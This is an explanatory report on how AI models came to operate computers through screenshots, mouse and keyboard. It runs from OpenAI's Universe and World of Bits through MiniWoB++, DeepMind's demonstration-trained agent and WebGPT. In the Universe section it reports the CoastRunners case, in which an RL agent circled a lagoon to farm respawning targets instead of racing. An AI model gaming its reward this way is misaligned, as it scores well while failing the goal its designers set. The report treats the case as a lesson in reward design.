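# Computer Use by AI Models: How It Was Developed, Why Labs Began Early, and How It Is Tested

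## What computer use is and how it works

Computer use is the ability of an AI model to operate ordinary software as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving a mouse and typing. The model receives a screenshot of a desktop, web page or phone, picks an action such as a click at a certain point, and receives a new screenshot showing the result. AI labs have pursued this since 2016, and it began to work well once they had large language models (LLMs) that could take in images as well as text.

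The best models are now close to people on some kinds of software and well behind on others. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks on desktops, phones and websites. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% on average, compared with 77.3% for people. Three models beat people on Linux, but the best result on iPhone software was 33.5 points below the human score.

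A model with computer use can open the settings window and turn off notifications itself, whereas a chatbot can explain how to do it. Such a model is an *agent* because it acts repeatedly toward a goal and gets the result of each action before choosing the next. Similarly, in *Efficient GUI Agents*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do not count an LLM with a screenshot in its prompt as an agent, because an agent's actions must also reach the interface.

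### Screens, APIs and scripts

A program's graphical user interface, or GUI, is the set of windows, buttons and fields that people use to operate it. Many programs also have an API, which lets other programs send them commands and data without going through the GUI. A model can book a meeting through an API by sending one message with the date, time and guests. Through the GUI, it has to find the calendar, click on the right day, fill in several fields and press Save.

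Where a good API exists, it is usually the better choice. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) rates APIs as generally more reliable and more efficient. But much software has no public API, or one that covers only some of its functions. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives dashboards, admin panels and long web forms as examples. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat an estimate that 60–80% of company workflows go through graphical interfaces, but the figure comes from a 2018 source, so it is a rough guide at best. Screen, mouse and keyboard work with nearly anything made for people, which is why OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes them as a universal interface.

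The gap in success rates between clicking through a GUI and writing code may also be closing. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compares the two on tasks from four competitions, using the same model and the same software operations for both. The gap was at most four points, and clicking came out ahead in half of the competitions, though its cost still differs from that of code.

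Offices automated clicking long before language models, using robotic process automation (RPA). *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) traces RPA back to screen scrapers, which recorded a person's exact mouse movements and replayed them. Later tools refer to the button itself instead of its position, so a script can still work after a button moves. But the script still follows fixed steps, and according to *UFO2* (2025), a software update that reorders some buttons or renames a menu can silently break it.

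A model reads the screen afresh each time, so a renamed button won't necessarily stop it. But scripts still work well when the interface is stable, as it was in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a script and an LLM agent fetched the breast-exam reports of 69 patients from the same laboratory website, twice, a week apart. The script handled 98.9% of the exams correctly and took 16 seconds per patient. The agent handled 96.5% correctly, took 207 seconds per patient, and cost about six times as much per report. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and by now old model, and a newer one would probably be more accurate.

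### The loop

The model never touches the mouse itself. A program around it, the *harness*, takes the screenshots, carries out the actions and sets the limits. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who want to connect Claude to a desktop, describes a cycle that OpenAI and Google also use with small variations:

1. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot.
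2. The model replies with an action in a fixed format: click at x, y; type this text; scroll down three notches; wait two seconds.
3. The harness carries out the action, usually on a virtual machine that is separate from the user's own files.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot and sends it back.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action, or until the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

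The wait action gives the page time to update before the next screenshot. A screenshot taken too early shows the old page, and the model may then repeat a click that has already worked. Without a limit on rounds, a model that is making no progress could keep clicking and running up charges indefinitely.

OpenAI's developer guide gives a small example in which the user wants a Filters panel open and the word "penguin" in a search box. The model first requests a screenshot. If the panel is closed, the model clicks "Show filters". It then returns two actions together, a left click inside the search box (at x = 405, y = 157) and an instruction to type "penguin". The harness performs both in order and sends a new screenshot, and the model reports that it has finished.

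The click in that pair has to land in the box because typed text goes to whichever field is active. If the click lands beside the box, "penguin" ends up in some other field or nowhere. The harness can't be relied on to catch this mistake. Anthropic tells developers to stop a group of actions when one of them fails, but a misplaced click doesn't count as a failure because the mouse button was still pressed and released as requested. The mistake becomes visible only in the next screenshot.

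### The loop as a decision process

Researchers usually describe this loop as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of making a series of decisions with incomplete information. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of computer use, defines the parts of this process roughly as follows.

- The **state** *s* is everything true of the machine at a given moment, including files, memory and windows hidden behind other windows.
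- The **observation** *o* is what the model receives: the instruction, plus a screenshot or a text description of the screen.
- The **action** *a* is a click, a keystroke and so on. It moves the machine from state *s*ₜ to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁.
- The **reward** *R* is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives at the end. It is 1 if the machine is in the state the task called for, and a fraction for partial success.

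The model's side of this is a *policy* π, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action given everything so far:

π(*a*ₜ | *o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

The model's input includes the whole history of the task, not just the latest screenshot, because the screen shows only part of the state. An order form can look the same before the first submission and after a failed one, so the model needs the history to decide whether to press the button again.

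### From the screenshot to the real screen

Researchers use the word *grounding* for finding the exact place on the screen that matches a described element, such as "the Save button". The model has to turn that place into numbers, and the numbers usually refer to a smaller picture than the real screen. Models accept images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives a limit of 1,568 pixels on the long side for the Claude 4.6 models and 2,576 for Opus 4.7. A 4K monitor is 3,840 pixels wide, so the harness has to shrink the screenshot first and convert the model's answer afterwards:

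x on the screen = x on the screenshot × (screen width ÷ screenshot width)

The y coordinate is scaled the same way, using the heights. Suppose the search box from the example is on a 3840×2160 screen and the model received a 1280×720 screenshot. The ratio is 3, so the click at (405, 157) becomes (1215, 471). If the harness skips this step, the click lands at (405, 157) on the big screen, far above and to the left of the box. Google's *Computer Use* describes a slightly different system, in which the model always gives coordinates on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. On a 1440×900 screen, (371, 470) becomes pixel (534, 423) after the harness drops the fraction.

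Shrinking the screenshot makes small targets harder to click. In one of Anthropic's examples, a checkbox 16 pixels wide on the 4K screen shrinks to about 5 pixels on the screenshot. If the checkbox covers columns 1000 to 1015 of the real screen, the model should aim for column 336 of the screenshot, which converts to 1008. An error of two pixels can still hit the checkbox, since 338 converts to 1014, but an error of three misses, since 339 converts to 1017. On a full-size screenshot, a click three pixels off would still hit the checkbox.

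Rounding alone can make a click miss a very thin target. Suppose the handle for resizing a spreadsheet column covers only pixel columns 1000 and 1001 on the screen. Column 333 of the screenshot converts to 999 and column 334 converts to 1002, so no whole-number coordinate hits the handle, however accurately the model locates it. For an ordinary button, rounding shifts the click by a pixel or two at most, which matters only if the model was already aiming near the edge.

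Claude can zoom in on part of the screen at full resolution, which helps it recognise a tiny icon and judge its position. But it still has to give the click in the coordinates of the full screenshot, so zooming does not let it specify a position more finely. For very small targets, Anthropic suggests using keyboard shortcuts or making the targets larger. Two popular techniques, cutting the screenshot into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over it, did not consistently help in the company's tests.

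### Pictures, page structure, or both

A harness can also send the model a text description of the screen. For a web page, this is the DOM, the browser's outline of the page. For other programs, it is the *accessibility tree*, which exists so that screen readers can read software aloud to blind people. Both list the elements with their roles, positions and, when available, names, such as a button named "Save". This *page structure* lets an agent pick an element from a list instead of estimating where it is.

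A screenshot lacks those exact positions and anything outside the visible area. It can also miss things that are visible on the screen. Anthropic notes that the operating system draws some dropdown menus, so a screenshot of the browser page does not include them, and the model seems to fail at the task when in fact it cannot see the menu.

Page structure also leaves out most colour and layout, and it names elements reliably only when developers have written the names. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, checked a collection of Android screens from 2024 that researchers use to train agents. Of the elements that needed a text description, 57% had one. The real coverage is somewhat better, since some of the unnamed images are probably decoration. For input controls such as text fields and checkboxes, the figure was 27%, or 31% if the grey hint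 text inside a field counts as a name. A wrong guess about one of these controls puts data in the wrong place.

The description can also be out of date, as *Tactile* (2026) points out, and it can fail to show which elements are in front of others. In a case study in *A11y-Compressor* (2026), the plain tree did not show that a dialog box was blocking the window behind it, so an agent could try to click on elements it could not reach. The agent that worked from screenshots often failed in the same situation because its clicks were imprecise.

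Sending a model both a screenshot and a text description of the interface is slower and more expensive than sending one. Models read text in *tokens*, which are pieces of words, and a screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens in Claude. Bai and colleagues cite raw DOMs of up to 800,000 tokens, although filtering can reduce a page to around a thousand. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that including the accessibility tree can add thousands of tokens at every step, and that one agent then needed more steps in Chrome and Visual Studio Code. Xie and colleagues also found that the extra information helped some models and misled others. Shen and colleagues used only screenshots for their main results because every platform can supply them.

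### How a model learns to do this

The most direct method is *behavioral cloning*. People carry out tasks while software records their screens and actions, and the model is then trained to produce the same action when it gets the same screen. The model learns a great deal this way, but good demonstrators rarely show how to recover from mistakes. One wrong click brings up a screen that was not in the recordings, where another error is more likely. Hu and colleagues give the standard result that if the model errs with probability ε at each step of a task with H steps, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to Hε, but in the worst case it grows in proportion to H²ε. For an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the first expression gives one mistake and the second gives 100, which means every step is wrong.

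In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to a reward. The model can learn to finish a task in fewer steps than the demonstrators took, and it gets practice in recovering from its own mistakes. The method suits computer use because a program can often check whether a file exists or a form went through.

RL is difficult here because the reward is usually *sparse*, with 1 for finishing the task and 0 for everything else. Suppose a learner clicks at random on a 1280×720 screen. A button of 100×30 pixels covers about one part in 307 of the screen. If a task needs five such buttons in the right order, five random clicks have about a one in 2.7 trillion chance of hitting them, and until that happens the learner gets no sign of progress. A model that has already learned from demonstrations succeeds now and then, so RL has some successes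 to reinforce. But a failed attempt of 100 steps still yields only a single zero, which doesn't show which step was wrong. Practice is also slow, at 0.5 to 2 seconds per step according to Hu and colleagues, and risky on live software, where a bad guess can delete a file or buy something.

### The separate skills

Computer use requires several skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. It has to *read the screen*, for example to recognise that a greyed-out button does nothing. It also needs *grounding* to click the right spot, and *planning* to know which menus to open and in what order. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Opus 4.6, but Opus reasoned better. More reasoning before each action helped with planning and with unexpected screens, but most steps in these tasks are a matter of seeing and pointing, and on the 4.6 models the highest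 reasoning setting was no more accurate than the one below it.

*Noticing errors* can't be taken for granted. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests explicitly telling it to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result.

The model also has to detect when the task is done. Xie and colleagues gave their agents two special actions for ending a task, DONE and FAIL, and made some tasks impossible on purpose so that FAIL is the right answer. Detecting when to stop is difficult because the goal often concerns state that isn't visible on the screen. Shen and colleagues describe a document that looks complete on the screen while the exported file is still wrong.

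## OpenAI's Universe and World of Bits, 2016–2017

OpenAI first tried to build computer use with Universe, a software platform released on 5 December 2016, when the lab was a year-old nonprofit. Universe sent an AI agent screen images from a game, website or desktop program, and the agent sent back keystrokes and mouse movements. Claude and GPT models now work in much the same loop, but the agents of 2016 started with far less knowledge. Researchers usually gave an agent no prior experience and let it "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials until it learned to repeat whatever had brought a reward, according to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016).

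World of Bits was the part of Universe that dealt with web browsers. Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, led the work, which became its own paper in 2017.

### How Universe worked

Each program ran in a Docker container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The agent connected to it through VNC (Virtual Network Computing), a remote-desktop system that people use to operate one computer from another. VNC sent the agent a 1024×768-pixel image of the screen up to 60 times a second and carried the agent's mouse and keyboard events back. A separate connection carried the reward and control messages, such as which game to start.

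VNC works with almost any program that displays on a screen, so OpenAI didn't have to change the program or give the agent access to its code. People could use the same connection, which let OpenAI compare agents with human players on the same games and collect demonstrations by saving the VNC traffic.

OpenAI wanted one process to control 20 environments at once. An *environment* is a game, page or program in which an agent practises. Reading every frame in full as raw pixels would have taken about 3 gigabytes per second, so OpenAI's engineers wrote a VNC client that updated the stored picture piece by piece. They got dozens of environments running at 60 frames per second with a delay of about 100 milliseconds.

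The agent's actions were just as low-level, with pressing a key and releasing it treated as separate events. OpenAI's *universe*, the documentation for the code, gives an example from a racing game called Dusk Drive. An agent that pressed the up arrow once and then did nothing would keep driving forward, because the browser treated the key as held down until the agent released it or the game restarted.

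### The games and their scores

The release contained about a thousand environments, nearly all of them games. OpenAI had gone through more than 30,000 Flash games, small games that ran in a web browser, and included 1,000 of them. It added the Atari games that researchers already used for RL, and 80 small browser tasks. Valve, EA and other publishers had given permission for larger games such as Portal, and Wolfram had for its mathematics program Mathematica, but OpenAI still had to connect many of these. The announcement included Grand Theft Auto V in the release, but according to the code's documentation it was not ready.

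Only 100 of the Flash games came with a reward. The other 900 could supply human demonstrations but gave an RL agent no reward to learn from. Researchers can read an Atari game's score from the program's memory, but each Flash game stores its score differently. OpenAI therefore read the scores from the screen, using a neural network it trained because ordinary text-recognition software struggled with the games' odd fonts and moving backgrounds.

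Even a score that the network could read did not always measure what the researchers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

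### Why OpenAI built it

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the lab had wanted something like Universe since the first conversations about founding it. In an interview for the Quartz article *A new tool lets artificially intelligent algorithms control computers*, he argued that a lack of suitable environments was making general problem-solving harder to work on. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, could not learn a different board game from an explanation of the rules. OpenAI's researchers thought an agent would become more general if it could practise on many tasks and carry its experience from one to the next.

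Games were the obvious place to begin. *OpenAI technical goals*, an early statement of the lab's plans by Sutskever, Brockman and colleagues, had described them as very diverse "virtual mini-worlds". But OpenAI meant to go well beyond games. Brockman told Wired, in an article that MacSurfer reproduces, that OpenAI's chosen domain was "everything that a human can do with a computer".

Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Quartz he hoped, for example, that an agent would learn from some tasks what certain buttons on the internet do and from others how to read, then apply both to a program it had never used, such as Photoshop. Researchers call this *transfer learning*. At launch, there was little evidence that agents could do this. Sutskever told Wired that OpenAI was already building agents that could carry at least some learning from one driving game to another, which is a much shorter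 step than from web pages to Photoshop.

OpenAI also intended Universe to measure progress. It compared Universe to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, on which error rates had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. In MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), Brockman explained that if the tasks were varied enough, an agent that did well across them must have learned something general.

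Jack Clark, who worked on Universe's partnerships and documentation, argued in Issue 19 of his newsletter *Import AI*, published on the day of the launch, that labs would compete over how many rich environments they could build or get access to. Agents need environments to act in, he wrote, whereas data, which most people in the field regarded as the scarce resource, had been the ​main constraint when researchers mostly trained programs to classify things. He pointed to Facebook and DeepMind, which were both turning StarCraft into a research platform, and to Microsoft, which had done the same with Minecraft.

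OpenAI had practical uses in mind from the start. It expected that agents might one day manage a person's email or calendar, look things up online or complete paid microtasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the browser tasks could lead to an AI that does many everyday chores. Karpathy doubted how much games would help with the real world, but an agent in a browser was in a sense already working in it, since the web gives access to so much other software and so many people.

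Emma Brunskill, an RL researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, was excited about the release but doubted that it would lead to a fully general AI. An RL agent has to make many mistakes to learn, which does no harm in a Flash game. Brunskill worked partly on education, and she did not want "a million students" to miss out on fractions while a program learned how to teach.

### World of Bits

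In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues set out to build web tasks that an agent could practise safely and repeatedly. They turned to the web because games lack the variety and realism of things people make for their own use. Web pages have both, but they change without notice and have no built-in way to score an agent's attempts. The tasks therefore had to stay the same between attempts and have a clear rule for success.

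The simplest tasks, called Mini World of Bits or *MiniWoB*, used small artificial pages instead of the live web. Each page was 210 pixels high and 160 wide, the size of an Atari screen. In some tasks, the agent only had to click a specific button, while in one of the harder ones it had to reply to a contact in a simulated email program. OpenAI compared the set to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers use to try out image-recognition methods before moving to harder images.

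Other tasks used real websites. In the flight-booking tasks, the agent received a list of details, such as "Departure City: New York", and had to enter them in a search form. In a later version of these tasks, documented in the Farama Foundation's *Environments List*, an agent gets a reward of −1 if it leaves a required field empty or navigates away from the page.

To get more variety, Shi and colleagues also asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, to invent tasks. Each worker wrote a question that a website could answer and then demonstrated how to find the answer with mouse and keyboard. An agent could learn to do the task from a recording of the demonstration.

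An agent that practises on a live airline site could flood it with requests or book real flights, and the site might look different the next day. Shi and colleagues solved both problems by saving the HTTP traffic, meaning the browser's requests to a website and the site's replies. During training, the agent received the saved replies, so the page behaved the same way each time. The copy was only an approximation of the website, because there might be no saved reply if an agent clicked on something that nobody had clicked on during the recording.

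### Why random clicking rarely earns a reward

A MiniWoB page has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels. A button of 40×15 pixels covers 600 of them, so a random click hits it 1 time in 56. If a task needs *k* such buttons in the right order, and the agent makes exactly *k* random clicks per attempt, the chance of success is

*P* = (600 ÷ 33,600)^*k* = (1/56)^*k*

Each extra button therefore makes success 56 times rarer. The waiting times below are based on 160 clicks per second. OpenAI's agents acted at about that rate in experiments with the online game slither.io, where one agent played 32 copies at once, acting five times a second in each.

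| Buttons in order | Chance per attempt | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 56 | 0.35 seconds |
| 2 | 1 in 3,136 | 39 seconds |
| 3 | 1 in about 176,000 | 55 minutes |
| 4 | 1 in about 9.8 million | 2.8 days |
| 5 | 1 in about 551 million | 199 days |

The small page makes random clicks much more likely to succeed. On Universe's full 1024×768-pixel screen, a random click would hit the same button about once in 1,311 tries, and three clicks in order would succeed about once in 2.3 billion tries.

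These figures assume that one wrong click ruins the attempt. If the agent could keep clicking after a miss, it would need 56 clicks on average for each button, or 168 for all three. Real pages are often somewhere in between, because a click on empty space does nothing but a click on the wrong button can end the task. On a page with six buttons of equal size, the first click that lands on any button is the right one 1 time in 6. The agent would then get all three right 1 time in 216, which an RL agent could manage.

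Typing the right text by chance is much harder. An agent that presses six letter keys at random will type "boston" on average once in 26⁶ (about 309 million) tries, and a flight search also needs a second city and a date. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) gives booking flights and replying to emails as examples of tasks where a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions.

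Brockman had told Quartz that a good challenge for AI research should be impossible with current methods but offer a way to get started and a smooth path of improvement from there. Many games have such a path because they award points throughout play. A web task that gives a reward only at the end lacks one unless its designers add rewards for partial progress. Designers who do this risk rewarding the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with CoastRunners.

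Simplifying the choice of actions does not remove the problem. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025), which still uses MiniWoB-sized pages to test RL with sparse rewards, divides the page into a 32 by 32 grid. This reduces the number of possible positions from 33,600 to 1,024, but the button covers the same share of the page, so a random click still hits it about 1 time in 56. The agent must also choose among four types of action, such as clicking and starting to drag. If only a click works, the chance falls to 1 in 224, and the chance of getting three such actions right in a row is about 1 in 11 million. Even this set-up leaves out tasks that require typing.

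### Demonstrations and results

Human demonstrations help an agent reach its first success sooner. If an agent learns from them to pick the right button half the time, it will pick three in a row correctly once in eight attempts on average. OpenAI reported at the launch that RL agents had failed to find the reward in some browser tasks but could learn those tasks by copying people. Shi and colleagues also used both behavioral cloning and RL.

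The agents in *World of Bits* completed a range of the web tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, *World of Bits* concluded that standard methods could achieve adequate results, but that "the gap between agents and humans remains large".

In the best-known result from Universe, OpenAI's example agent trained for an hour on Pong, a simple table-tennis game, and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to +21. Human players scored −11, but the game ran at four times its normal speed, which put them at a large disadvantage. The result showed that an agent could learn quick, precise movements through a remote desktop. But Pong gives a reward after every point and requires no reading, so the result was weak evidence of whether the same agent could fill in a form.

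OpenAI also got RL to work on several racing games after some standard adjustments, so agents could learn through the connection when rewards came often. The browser tasks were harder because rewards were rare and the tasks came with written instructions. An agent trained from scratch had to use those rare rewards to learn what the words meant as well as how to do the task.

### Playing in real time

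Universe ran in real time. OpenAI warned developers that an agent could not take "thinking breaks", because the game went on whether or not the agent acted. Over the public internet, an agent's reaction took about 150 milliseconds on average: 110 for the picture to arrive, 10 to choose an action and 30 for the action to take effect. At 60 frames per second, the game advanced nine frames in that time.

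People are slower still, with an average reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, according to OpenAI. But the delay in Universe also varied, which makes learning harder. The same key press in response to the same picture could hit the ball one time and miss it another, so the agent needed more attempts to learn whether the action was good.

Researchers could reduce the delay to about 40 milliseconds by running everything on one machine, but they could not speed up the game. *Playing SNES in the Retro Learning Environment* (2016), which presented a competing platform that ran its games locally, criticised Universe for lower frame rates and longer training times. An independent developer, unixpickle, built *μniverse*, an alternative that used newer browser games and controlled their clock, so it could pause a game for a slow agent or run it faster than real time on a fast machine. The developer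 also wanted to avoid glitches in Universe's automatic handling of menus, the neural network that read the scores, and buttons such as "Main Menu" that could take an agent out of its game.

Real-time play would have been an even bigger obstacle for today's models, which often take seconds to choose a click. Most office software waits for the user, so a harness can wait for the model too. Delays still matter in games and other software where the screen keeps changing. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) includes tasks in which the clock keeps running while the agent requests a screenshot. Its agent program runs on the same machine as the environment and connects to it directly, because going through a central server would delay every action and screenshot.

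### What became of Universe

OpenAI eventually abandoned Universe and directed its users to a new platform, Gym Retro. The last change to Universe's example agent was on 7 April 2018, according to the code's catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *universe-starter-agent*. OpenAI had planned to publish tools for adding new environments and a large set of human demonstrations, and the online documentation still lists both as upcoming.

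With *Gym Retro*, OpenAI kept the goal of building general agents but dropped computer use, including the browser tasks. The platform offers about 1,000 classic video games, which run in emulators, programs that imitate old game consoles. For each game, a file lists where the console's memory holds values such as the score, and the reward comes from those values. This removes the need to read scores from the screen, but it works only for programs whose memory researchers can inspect and understand. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), the paper that introduced the platform, still aimed to test whether agents could transfer what they had learned, now from one video game environment to another.

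The delays probably explain part of this change, since local games are faster and easier to run, but they can't explain why the web tasks were so hard. A faster connection would have let an agent try more random clicks, but clicking five buttons in order would still have taken 56 times as many attempts as clicking four, and the agent would still have had to learn to read. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, later called Universe a correct idea that came about a decade too early, according to TeamDay's interview summary, *John Schulman*.

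World of Bits outlasted Universe, the platform it came from. Years later, OpenAI's developers called the computer-use part of ChatGPT agent "World of Bits 2". Other researchers kept using the small pages as a test, and the Farama Foundation's version still includes the flight-booking tasks. In 2018, Liu and colleagues addressed the sparse-reward problem by using human demonstrations to limit which actions an agent would try at each step.

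## DeepMind's demonstrations and the turn to language models, 2018–2023

Imitating human demonstrations was not enough to solve the web tasks in World of Bits. Liu and colleagues at Stanford reported that an agent trained first on demonstrations and then with RL often did no better than one trained with RL alone. In 2018 the team, which included Tianlin Shi and Percy Liang, who had both worked on World of Bits, tried using demonstrations in a different way. In 2022, DeepMind showed that imitation does help with several hundred times as much demonstration data. In 2023, researchers who started from a language model needed only two or three demonstrations per task.

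### Turning a demonstration into a workflow

The Stanford method, *workflow-guided exploration*, uses a demonstration to narrow down what the agent tries. Suppose someone records how to forward an email. A program turns the recording into a *workflow*, a list of general steps:

1. Click an email title.
2. Click a "Forward" button.
3. Type an email address into a text box.
4. Click a "Send" button.

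The workflow leaves open which email to click and which address to type, so the agent can try it on a different inbox.

Each recorded click fits many descriptions. A click on Bob's email could become "click something near the text 'Bob'", which is no use when the next email comes from Alice. It could also become "click any block on the page", which rules out very little. The program therefore lists every description that its small rule language allows, and the agent learns through RL which of them lead to rewards. At step *t* of demonstration *d*, it picks a description *z* with probability

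P(*z* | *d*, *t*) ∝ exp(ψ)

where ψ is a learned score for that description at that step. It then picks at random from the actions that fit:

P(*a* | *z*, *s*) = 1 ÷ (number of actions on page *s* that fit *z*)

If a task takes four clicks on a page with 40 elements, random choices succeed once in 40⁴ attempts, or 2.56 million. If the workflow narrows each choice to four elements, they succeed once in 4⁴ attempts, or 256.

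The first formula doesn't include the page, so the agent follows its workflow without reading the page and would make a poor finished system. But it only has to succeed occasionally, because its successes are stored as examples. A neural network that does read the page learns from these examples and from its own later attempts. In one task, the agent had to find a certain tweet and act on it, for example by replying. Workflows alone succeeded 2% of the time, while the network reached 100%. The network is also less likely to memorise the human recordings, because it never trains on them directly.

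### MiniWoB++

Liu and colleagues tested the method on MiniWoB and on harder tasks of their own, which they released as *MiniWoB++*. The new tasks had more steps, forms whose layout changed between attempts, and instructions in everyday language. The table gives success rates on five of them.

| Task | Cloning, then RL | Workflows alone | Network trained with workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick 5–12 named checkboxes | 0% | 43% | 84% |
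| Tick checkboxes described by synonyms | 51% | 34% | 94% |
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 5% | 78% | 100% |
| Act on a set number of matching tweets | 2% | 3% | 42% |
| Act on all matching tweets | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The workflow method beat cloning followed by RL by an average of 42 percentage points over 11 tasks, including these five. The cloned agent tended to press Submit before it had ticked all the boxes, probably because that click occurred in every demonstration while the boxes varied. It also got stuck ticking and unticking the same box. Workflows avoided both problems, but the network could learn only if they produced some successes, and in the last task they produced none.

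On several of the hardest tasks, 10 demonstrations with workflows gave better results than 1,000 with cloning and RL. The claim that the method was over 100 times as efficient is based on this comparison. The figure covers only demonstrations, not the trial-and-error practice the agent still needed.

The method also worked on a copy of Alaska Airlines' mobile booking page, which had more than 200 elements and usually took at least 11 actions to complete. A random agent's chance of earning any reward was below 1 in 10²⁰. The new agent earned 0.97 out of 1 on average with a single demonstration, while the World of Bits agent earned 0.57 with about 80 demonstrations.

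The drawback was that the agent could only click an element in the DOM or type words taken from the instruction. Liu and colleagues therefore left out half of MiniWoB's 80 public tasks, including those that required algebra or measuring an angle.

### DeepMind's 2.4 million demonstrations

DeepMind went back to training agents simply by having them copy people and practice. For *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (2022), Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues paid 77 people to carry out all 104 MiniWoB++ tasks repeatedly, which produced more than 2.4 million demonstrations in about 6,300 hours. World of Bits had used 17 hours of recordings, and an agent that only copied them had solved just 5% more tasks than one acting at random.

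At each step, DeepMind's agent received four inputs:

- a picture of the page, 165×220 pixels in size
- the instruction
- a list of the page's elements, taken from the DOM
- a list of strings that the task might require, such as the name of a city

The agent then chose one of ten types of action. Seven used the mouse (such as move, click, press and release), two used the keyboard, and one did nothing. For a mouse movement, it also chose a position on a 51 by 51 grid. To enter text, it could press single keys or insert a string from the list. It also had a memory of earlier steps, which helps in tasks where things move.

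Cloning and RL ran at the same time, with equal weight:

total loss = cloning loss + RL loss

The *loss* is the number that training is meant to reduce. Before training, the researchers removed the roughly 5% of demonstrations that had failed and cut moments when the person was doing nothing.

### Results against people

The agent's average score across all the tasks matched that of the human participants. Neither cloning nor RL alone came close. The scores below, where 1 is perfect, show differences that don't appear in the average.

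| Task | People | Cloning and RL | Cloning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Forward an email | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Tick many checkboxes | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Click moving items | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Repeat a sequence of button presses | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Find and delete a file in a terminal | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

People probably did badly at clicking moving items because network delay made them miss. The agent failed to repeat the button sequence because it saw the screen only about twice a second and often missed a button lighting up. The researchers couldn't explain why it failed in the terminal, a window for typed commands, even though it could handle other typing tasks.

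The agent kept improving with more demonstrations, up to the full set. With a thousandth of them, or about six hours, it did no better than with RL alone. Humphreys and colleagues concluded that World of Bits had used the right method with too little data. They also argued that the agent hadn't simply memorised the answers, since the flight task alone has more than 1.9 billion variations.

Sutskever had hoped in 2016 that agents would carry skills from one program to another, and DeepMind found some support for this. One agent trained on all 104 tasks did much better than 104 separate agents, each trained on one task with the same amount of practice per task. Practice on one task therefore helped with others, but the comparison included only tasks the agent had trained on, so it doesn't show how the agent would do on a new one.

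### Why a mouse and keyboard

Humphreys and colleagues had their agent use a mouse and keyboard, whereas the Stanford agent acted on page elements directly. They did so partly because people and the agent would then produce the same kind of actions, which made the recordings easier to copy. Many of the tasks also involve dragging or clicking a certain point in a drawing, which a command to click a given element can't express.

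They also expected skills learned this way to transfer better to software outside the browser and to pages without a compact DOM. Such transfer is the most important reason for computer use, but they had no evidence for it yet because they ran all their experiments in MiniWoB++. They hoped that people would eventually use such agents and that feedback on failures would lead to better ones.

Unlike a human user, the agent relied more on the DOM than on the picture of the page. Its performance fell by 75% when the researchers removed the DOM. Removing the picture did much less harm, even in tasks about shapes and lines, because MiniWoB++ lists those shapes in the DOM. Ordinary software often doesn't list them this way, and the researchers said the agent would have to get better at working from pixels.

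More surprisingly, the agent could still fill in forms without the list of strings, because it had learned from the demonstrations to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the right box. In another experiment, the agent did worse when it clicked on elements directly instead of using the mouse, but the comparison wasn't quite fair because the demonstrations were of people using a mouse.

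### WebGPT

OpenAI had meanwhile returned to web browsing with a language model. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to look up answers to questions. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman was one of the project's leaders.

WebGPT browsed the web through text, without a screen or mouse, so it falls outside computer use in the strict sense. At each step, the model received a written summary that included the question and the text of the current page. It replied with a command, such as to run a search, follow a link, scroll, or save a quotation. After browsing, it wrote an answer based on the quotations.

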